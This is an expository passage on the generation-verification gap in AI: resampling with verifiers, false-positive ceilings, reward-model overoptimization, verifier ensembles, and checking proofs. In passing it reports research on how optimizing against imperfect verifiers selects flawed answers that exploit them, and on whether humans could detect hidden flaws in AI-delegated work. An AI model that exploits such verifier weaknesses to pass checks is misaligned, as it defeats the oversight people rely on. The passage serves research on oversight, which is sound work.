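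Several attempts by a weaker model can also cost less than one attempt by a stronger model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for \$10.80 in total. One attempt by the stronger GPT-4o solved 24.0% for \$39. With 250 attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 56%, when the record for a single attempt was 43%. These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. A developer with a new bug often has no test that covers it, so would have to choose among the 250 attempts some other way.

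Mathematics problems without an answer key show how much that matters. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer problems from MATH and tried three ways of choosing:

- taking a majority vote;
- taking the answer with the highest score from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers;
- taking a vote weighted by those scores.

Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of the three methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting cannot find a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples. A good verifier could have found such rare answers if the reasoning behind them was sound. It usually was on GSM8K, where the researchers read 105 solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

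### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Let $t$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and $f$ its false positive rate. On each attempt, the program gets an accepted correct answer with probability $pt$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise it tries again. The answer it finally returns is therefore correct with probability

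$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts make the program more likely to return an answer but do not make that answer more likely to be right. With $p = 5\%$ and $t = 1$, a false positive rate of 5% limits accuracy to 51%, and a rate of 1% limits it to 84%. To reach 99%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,900. A proof checker has $f = 0$ and therefore no such limit, provided that the formal statement is the intended one.

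Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which accepted programs were correct. In one false positive, a function that should return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. The function passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

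A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but the formula may explain part of the effect more simply. With $f = 5\%$ and $t = 1$, the ceiling is 95% for a model that is right half the time and 51% for one that is right 5% of the time.

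The ceiling applies to each question separately, so on a mix of easy and hard questions, more attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. For example, half of the questions might have $p = 50\%$ and the other half $p = 1\%$, again with $f = 5\%$ and $t = 1$. After one attempt each, most of the accepted answers are to easy questions, and 87% of accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, the verifier accepts an answer to every question, and only 56% are correct, because the extra attempts go mostly to the hard questions, where most accepted answers are wrong.

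If a wrong answer does harm, it can therefore be better to stop early. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing for no answer and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The right penalty depends on the application, and they did not estimate it for any real application.

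### Which model should check the answers

Later work has carried the analysis from unit tests to language models as judges. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Each verifier saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". From one round of these verdicts they computed

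$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{generator accuracy},$$

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. This is close to the generation-verification gap for a verifier that says only yes or no. With $p = 5\%$, $t = 1$ and $f = 5\%$, the gain is $51 - 5 = 46$ points.

To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues ran resampling with all 144 generator-verifier pairings of 12 models. The generator had up to ten attempts, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one counted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is safer for ranking verifiers than for forecasting improvement, because on questions of mixed difficulty, precision from a single round overstates the accuracy that resampling eventually reaches, as with the 87% and 56%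 above.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family (such as another size of Qwen3), and most from a verifier in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at checking their own answers. Among the 21 models with post-training (the further training that base models lack), those that solved more problems had higher false positive rates on their own family's answers and slightly lower rates on other families' answers.

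This is probably because similar models make similar mistakes. If the generator and verifier misread a question the same way, the verifier reaches the same wrong answer and accepts it. Similarity thus raises $f$ in the ceiling formula. Lu and colleagues measured similarity by turning each model's solutions into vectors that represent their content and comparing the vectors. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. But these are correlations, and they can't distinguish shared mistakes from a preference for familiar-looking reasoning.

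A second explanation is that reasoning models often check their work before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check by the same model to catch. A search for phrases such as "let me check" found self-checking in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For both Qwen generations, post-training lowered the gain from self-verification and raised the gain from checking answers from other model families.

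The task matters as well. Gains were larger for sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics problems than for matrix multiplication and questions of fact.

### Verifiers that give scores

Many verifiers return a score, which lets a program rank all $n$ answers instead of stopping at the first acceptable one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a simple model of this. Let $G$ be an answer's true quality and $P$ its score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

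$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is noise unrelated to any of the scores. Picking the highest score selects for $P$ but not for $Z$, which still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_n)].$$

The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If a verifier's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with answer quality, the answer it picks from 100 samples averages half that, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect verifier gets about the same from six samples (1.27). With 1,000 samples the imperfect verifier reaches 1.62, which a perfect one matches with twelve. The gain grows slowly, in proportion to roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, but it has no ceiling, because in this model a higher score always means a better answer on average.

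Selecting by real scores can work better or worse than the correlation implies. Reddy and Karmakar had Claude models rate Python programs without running them. One judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.12 with the test results, yet choosing the best of 32 programs by those scores achieved 74% of what perfect selection would have, because the judge was good at putting a correct program at the top. In an artificial programming task, a learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect verifier's result at $n = 4{,}096$. The result depends on how well the scores rank the top few answers, which a single correlation over all answers can fail to reflect.

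### When more selection makes answers worse

Quality can fall as $n$ grows, although the normal model never predicts this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains something the verifier overrates so badly that the answer gets the top score. Among ten samples, such an answer appears 1% of the time and hardly matters. Among 5,000, it appears 99% of the time, and the verifier picks it.

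Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models on its labels, then picked the answers those models scored highest. As they chose among more answers, the gold-standard score of the chosen answers first rose and then stalled or fell. The same happened when they used those models' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

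More training data for the verifier postpones the decline, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answer pairs and measured the highest true quality each could reach with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in data multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

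This decline does not always happen. In a very small programming task, Reddy and Karmakar found that the true score of the selected programs peaked near $n = 512$ and then fell, but it kept improving when they selected programs by running them. In a richer task, the score levelled off with a weak verifier and was still improving at $n = 4{,}096$ with a stronger one.

### Combining weak verifiers

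Several verifiers that make different mistakes can catch more errors together than any one of them, but a plain average counts inaccurate verifiers as much as accurate ones. If their errors are independent, we can estimate each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, and so weight them by accuracy without an answer key.

Take three verifiers, equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, and suppose half of the answers are correct. Verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Write $a_i$ for the accuracy of verifier $i$ and $c_{ij}$ for twice the agreement rate minus one. Independence implies $c_{ij} = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$, and so

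$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

If verifier 1 is better than chance, its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. Weaver turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It needs the correct answers to about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the generator is right. Choosing among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. A single answer averaged 68.4%, majority voting 72.2% and coverage 91.9%. The paper uses "generation-verification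 gap" for the difference between coverage and the system's accuracy, here 4.2 points. A better verifier shrinks this gap but widens the gap as it is usually defined.

Running dozens of verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Weaver also includes a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate its combined score. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

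Verifiers trained on similar data rarely make independent errors. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this problem without using any labelled answers. It turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes, searching for cut-offs that make the votes look as independent as possible in groups of three. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy from the votes, uses those estimates to guess which answers are correct, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to the guesses. It can do this separately for each question, which helps when a verifier is good at algebra but bad at chemistry.

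Lee and colleagues measured the accuracies in the table using 100 answers per question for the first three sets and 50 for the others.

| Questions | One answer | Plain average of verifiers | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
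| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| IMO Shortlist (olympiad problems) | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

FUSE roughly matches Weaver without labels, although Weaver did better on GPQA Diamond when a smaller Llama model wrote the answers. The plain average is a stronger baseline than Weaver's paper suggests. That paper averaged only ten reward models and got 71.4% on MMLU Pro, compared with 87.0% for the average in the table. It also reports 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, well above the 64.1% in the rerun.

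The most sobering result is on Humanity's Last Exam, where FUSE gained 2.2 of the 47.9 points available, with GPT-5.2 among its seven verifiers. A perfect verifier would score 100%, because Gemini 3 Pro answered each of the 649 questions correctly at least once in 50 attempts. On the olympiad problems, nine verifiers of similar strength made nearly independent errors, and a plain average works best under those conditions.

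### Checking parts of an answer

Some answers are hard to check as a whole but can be checked in part. A description of a medical scan, for example, may make separate claims about the organ, the type of image and a finding. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the candidate answers into such claims and records which answers assert or deny each one, so a single check counts for some candidates and against others. When resources for checking are limited, the program chooses the checks most likely to change which answer wins, relative to the resources each check uses.

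In the ideal case, where 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, checking the claims individually identifies the right candidate in six checks. Testing whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success.

The method beat majority voting by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four sets of medical image questions, with 16 candidate answers per question, and on two of the sets the uncertainty range included zero. The gains were small partly because the checks were weak. On a scale where 0.5 means no information, a large vision-language model's verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Its verdicts on whole answers scored 0.61 to 0.72 but used twice as much of the budget.

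The other limit was a lack of correct candidates. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level questions, majority voting chose a wrong answer 1,333 times. In 706 of those cases, none of the 16 candidates was correct, so even a perfect verifier could not have selected a correct answer.

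## Where checking is as hard as finding, or harder

Self-training and best-of-n sampling both need a verifier that judges answers better than the generator produces them. For some tasks, however, checking an answer is harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051. Confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors takes more work, and for products with many hundreds of digits nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. The check becomes easy if the generator, which chose the primes, gives them to the verifier as a certificate.

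### The argument from programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. A problem is in NP only if its "yes" answers are quick to check with a certificate. So P ≠ NP, if true, would show only that checking can be easier than finding among problems that are already easy to check.

Wentworth's counterexample concerns halting. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose such an algorithm, $H$, existed. Someone could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, looping forever if $H$ predicts a halt and halting if $H$ predicts a loop. Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ cannot exist. Running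 the program can't always settle the question either, because a program that is still running after a year may still stop later.

The discussion that followed traced the difficulty to claims about all inputs, especially when an adversary may have supplied the thing being checked. Suppose a contractor delivers a program that reads a 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one value. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, so a trillion random tests have a one in 18 million chance of hitting the bad one. An honest programmer avoids the flaw by not putting it in. An input that triggers a flaw is a short certificate that the program has one, but the claim that a program has no flaw is a co-NP claim, and nobody knows a general short certificate for claims of that kind.

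### The replies

One commenter replied that a verifier does not have to be able to check every program. A customer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can send it back and ask for one that more obviously halts. Many websites likewise let users format comments only in a restricted notation such as Markdown, because it is hard to confirm that arbitrary web-page code is harmless. This policy rejects some correct answers, and it fails if no correct answer is easy to verify.

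The same commenter pointed out that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. Whoever discovers the bad 64-bit value can demonstrate it in a single run. A developer could therefore have AI systems attack code that another AI wrote, and people would check only the reported attacks. The commenter had looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking C programs that hide malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Another participant correctly objected that fixing one reported problem after another does not prove that none is left. A lack of reports is reassuring only if the attackers would probably have found a flaw if one existed.

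A more mathematical reply was that Wentworth's comparison depends on a fixed way of checking. If an algorithm $A$ can, for every input to a yes-or-no problem, either find a proof of "yes" or report that none exists, we can define a new proof system in which every proof is blank and the verifier runs $A$. Checking in the new system is no harder than finding was in the old one, so checking is never harder than finding if the proof system can be chosen freely. No such $A$ exists for the halting problem, where finding is as impossible as checking. Wentworth's example makes checking look harder because it compares writing one convenient program with judging all programs. But the reply shows only that checking is no harder than finding, and a verifier that runs $A$ repeats all of the generator's work.

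Wentworth answered that people would not notice flaws they cannot detect, so the absence of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Wentworth added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often cannot confirm a flaw in an argument even after a lawyer points it out. Another commenter thought other explanations for juries' unreliability were more likely. The first commenter proposed counting the flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and studying software, where running an attack shows whether it works.

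Wentworth's example shows that complexity theory supports no general rule that checking is easier than finding, and that judging whatever answer one is given can be harder than producing a good one. The replies show that checking becomes much easier when the verifier can refuse answers, demand evidence and use critics. Neither argument establishes how often people accept something that looks obviously right but is wrong. This false positive rate has to be measured. The proposed count of flaws that were slow to confirm would help, but it would still require extrapolating to flaws that nobody finds.

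Wentworth took the disagreement further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). The post attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make it sensible to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks most household goods have faults that buyers miss because they do not know what to look for, and expects delegated research to go wrong in the same way. This evidence is fairly weak because, as one commenter noted, almost any product could be improved with enough study, so the question is how much study it takes.

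The comments also contain better examples. A shopper cannot write down a test for which fridge best serves their long-term values. If 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part works, and the product fails, a worker may never learn whether their part was at fault. Another commenter objected that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem, so asking whether it is in NP makes no sense. If so, results about NP offer no reassurance about such choices, which was Wentworth's original point.

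### When a verifier gives the solution away

A verifier can also be so informative that the gap disappears. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, analyse verifiers that read a solution step by step and accept or reject each step in light of the previous ones. Suppose every problem has one reference solution with $T$ steps, each from a set $\Sigma$ of possible steps, and the verifier accepts a partial solution only if the reference solution begins that way. A generator then needs no skill. It tries possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, does the same for the second step, and finishes after at most

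$$T \cdot |\Sigma|$$

checks. With 20 steps and 50 possibilities for each, that is 1,000 checks, although there are about $10^{34}$ complete sequences. Conversely, anyone who can generate the reference solution can check a proposed one by comparing the two.

A verifier that rejects valid steps that lead nowhere, as well as mistakes, helps guide the search for a proof. A proof assistant doesn't provide this guidance, because it accepts every valid step, useful or not.

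The gap remains if the verifier judges only complete solutions. Balcan and colleagues' example uses logical formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment, where each step sets one variable. Checking a complete assignment is easy, but no fast randomised algorithm can find the assignment for every such formula unless RP = NP, which most researchers think is false. (RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve while erring only when the correct answer is "yes".) With a verifier that could judge single steps, 60 checks would be enough to solve a 60-variable formula, so judging the single step "$x_1$ is true" must itself be hard. The gap also remains if $\Sigma$ is huge. If one step sets all 60 variables, checking that step is easy, but there are $2^{60}$ steps to try.

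Balcan and colleagues also explain how trial and error can defeat an accurate verifier. Suppose a verifier errs on only 1% of the kind of solutions it was trained on. If it rejects a model's fifth step, the model will replace that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The final solution may be unlike anything in the training data, so the 1% figure no longer applies, even though the model has no intent to deceive. A safer verifier would accept no faulty solutions on most problems, but it can take far more data to train. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data include them all, the number of training problems needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. If each problem has many correct solutions and the data include only one, chosen at random, the number of training problems needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate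 verifiers.

### Recognising and recalling facts

*The Future of Facts*, by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, separates three kinds of generation-verification gap. Computational gaps occur in tasks such as mathematics, where a solution can be worked out and compared with a correct answer. Factual gaps occur when a model can recognise a fact that it cannot recall. Unlike a mathematical solution, a fact has no intermediate steps to check. Aesthetic gaps are like that of a reader who can recognise great prose but cannot write it, and they are the hardest to measure because there is no objective score.

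Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts to control what models had seen. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. They then asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. With more training the gap usually closed, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the standard measure of how well a model fits its data, did not show when the gap opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the ability to produce the facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

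When the models were trained on sentences that changed a fact, they produced the new answer but confirmed both the new one and the old one. None of the sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong. Real updates often leave this out too. For example, an article about a new prime minister need not mention that the previous one has left office. A model that filters answers by its own judgment could therefore accept outdated ones.

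Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, using stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify better-covered facts but not reliably produce them, and could do both for the best-covered facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not close the gap, and smaller versions of the models had wider gaps. The models also had trouble with facts that change. They were better at rejecting a random top-ten song for a given chart position than a song that had held that position a week earlier or later.

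These results change how to interpret the near-zero gap on trivia questions. Song and colleagues attributed it to facts the models had never learned, whereas Davidson and colleagues propose that the models had seen the trivia often enough both to produce and to recognise the answers. Neither explanation covers every question. The best model answered only 41% correctly, so it had learned some of the facts well but not others. Such a mixture would also leave little gap.

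The two studies also measured different things. Song and colleagues filtered each model's own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers. A model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject, because it already rates them as plausible. The new experiments show that factual gaps exist and depend on exposure, but not that a model could use them to improve its own answers.

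### Checking informal proofs

Written proofs again show the asymmetry that complexity theory leads one to expect, at least for capable models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it was unjustified or relied on an earlier mistake. They accepted 58% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

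Each model then judged its own steps. On nearly all problems, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, so to score higher it must reject more wrong steps than correct ones. When most of a solution is wrong, a model could do this by rejecting everything. But the result also held for solutions that were mostly right, so it still supports the asymmetry.

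Weaker models did not have this advantage. The lower a verifier ranked in Pandit and colleagues' tests, the more wrong steps it approved, and the lowest-ranked approved nearly everything. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5 scored 87% and Llama-3.3-70B 54%. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, so some skill at finding proofs may be necessary for checking them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro generalized an equation it had proved for only a single input, and a 36-billion-parameter verifier accepted the step. Longer reasoning helped the verifiers tested, but taking a majority vote over many quick judgments by one small model did not.

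### What people still check in a formal proof

A proof assistant catches every invalid step, but it cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. That had to be checked separately for Anthropic's and OpenAI's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models, not people, compared Anthropic's formal proof with the printed one. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could check it. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's proof the day after its release and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the slightly weaker bound.

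Some of the remaining work was further machine checking. Both formal proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, the independent researcher Carlos Toledo reported checks in November that connect the two models, although some of the connecting steps are still in prose. A person still has to judge whether the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one, which Toledo says "remains a reading, not a theorem". Checking is still easier than finding here because a person has to read only the definitions and the statement, which are far shorter than the proof.

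Understanding the argument takes longer. OpenAI asked the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it before release. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports plans for a working group to write a version people can fully follow, with an online meeting by the end of 2026 and one in person in 2027.

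Fortnow's blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours confirming each step of a difficult proof, but could not explain the intuition behind it when an adviser asked. Mathematicians now often look for the intuition behind a proof by finding a simpler one. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians working with AI produced a series of simpler versions within weeks, one of them three pages long.

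### Tests that miss what people want

A software test suite can also run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes to real software issues. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct code. These false negatives distort scores. If the tests for a fifth of the tasks reject a model's correct code, a model that solves every task scores only 80%. To score higher, it would have to match details that the tests happen to require, whether or not a user would want them.

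FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, instead measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project). This is closer to what developers want from a coding model, but it is harder to check, because a maintainer may reject working code that is difficult to read or maintain, and two maintainers may disagree.
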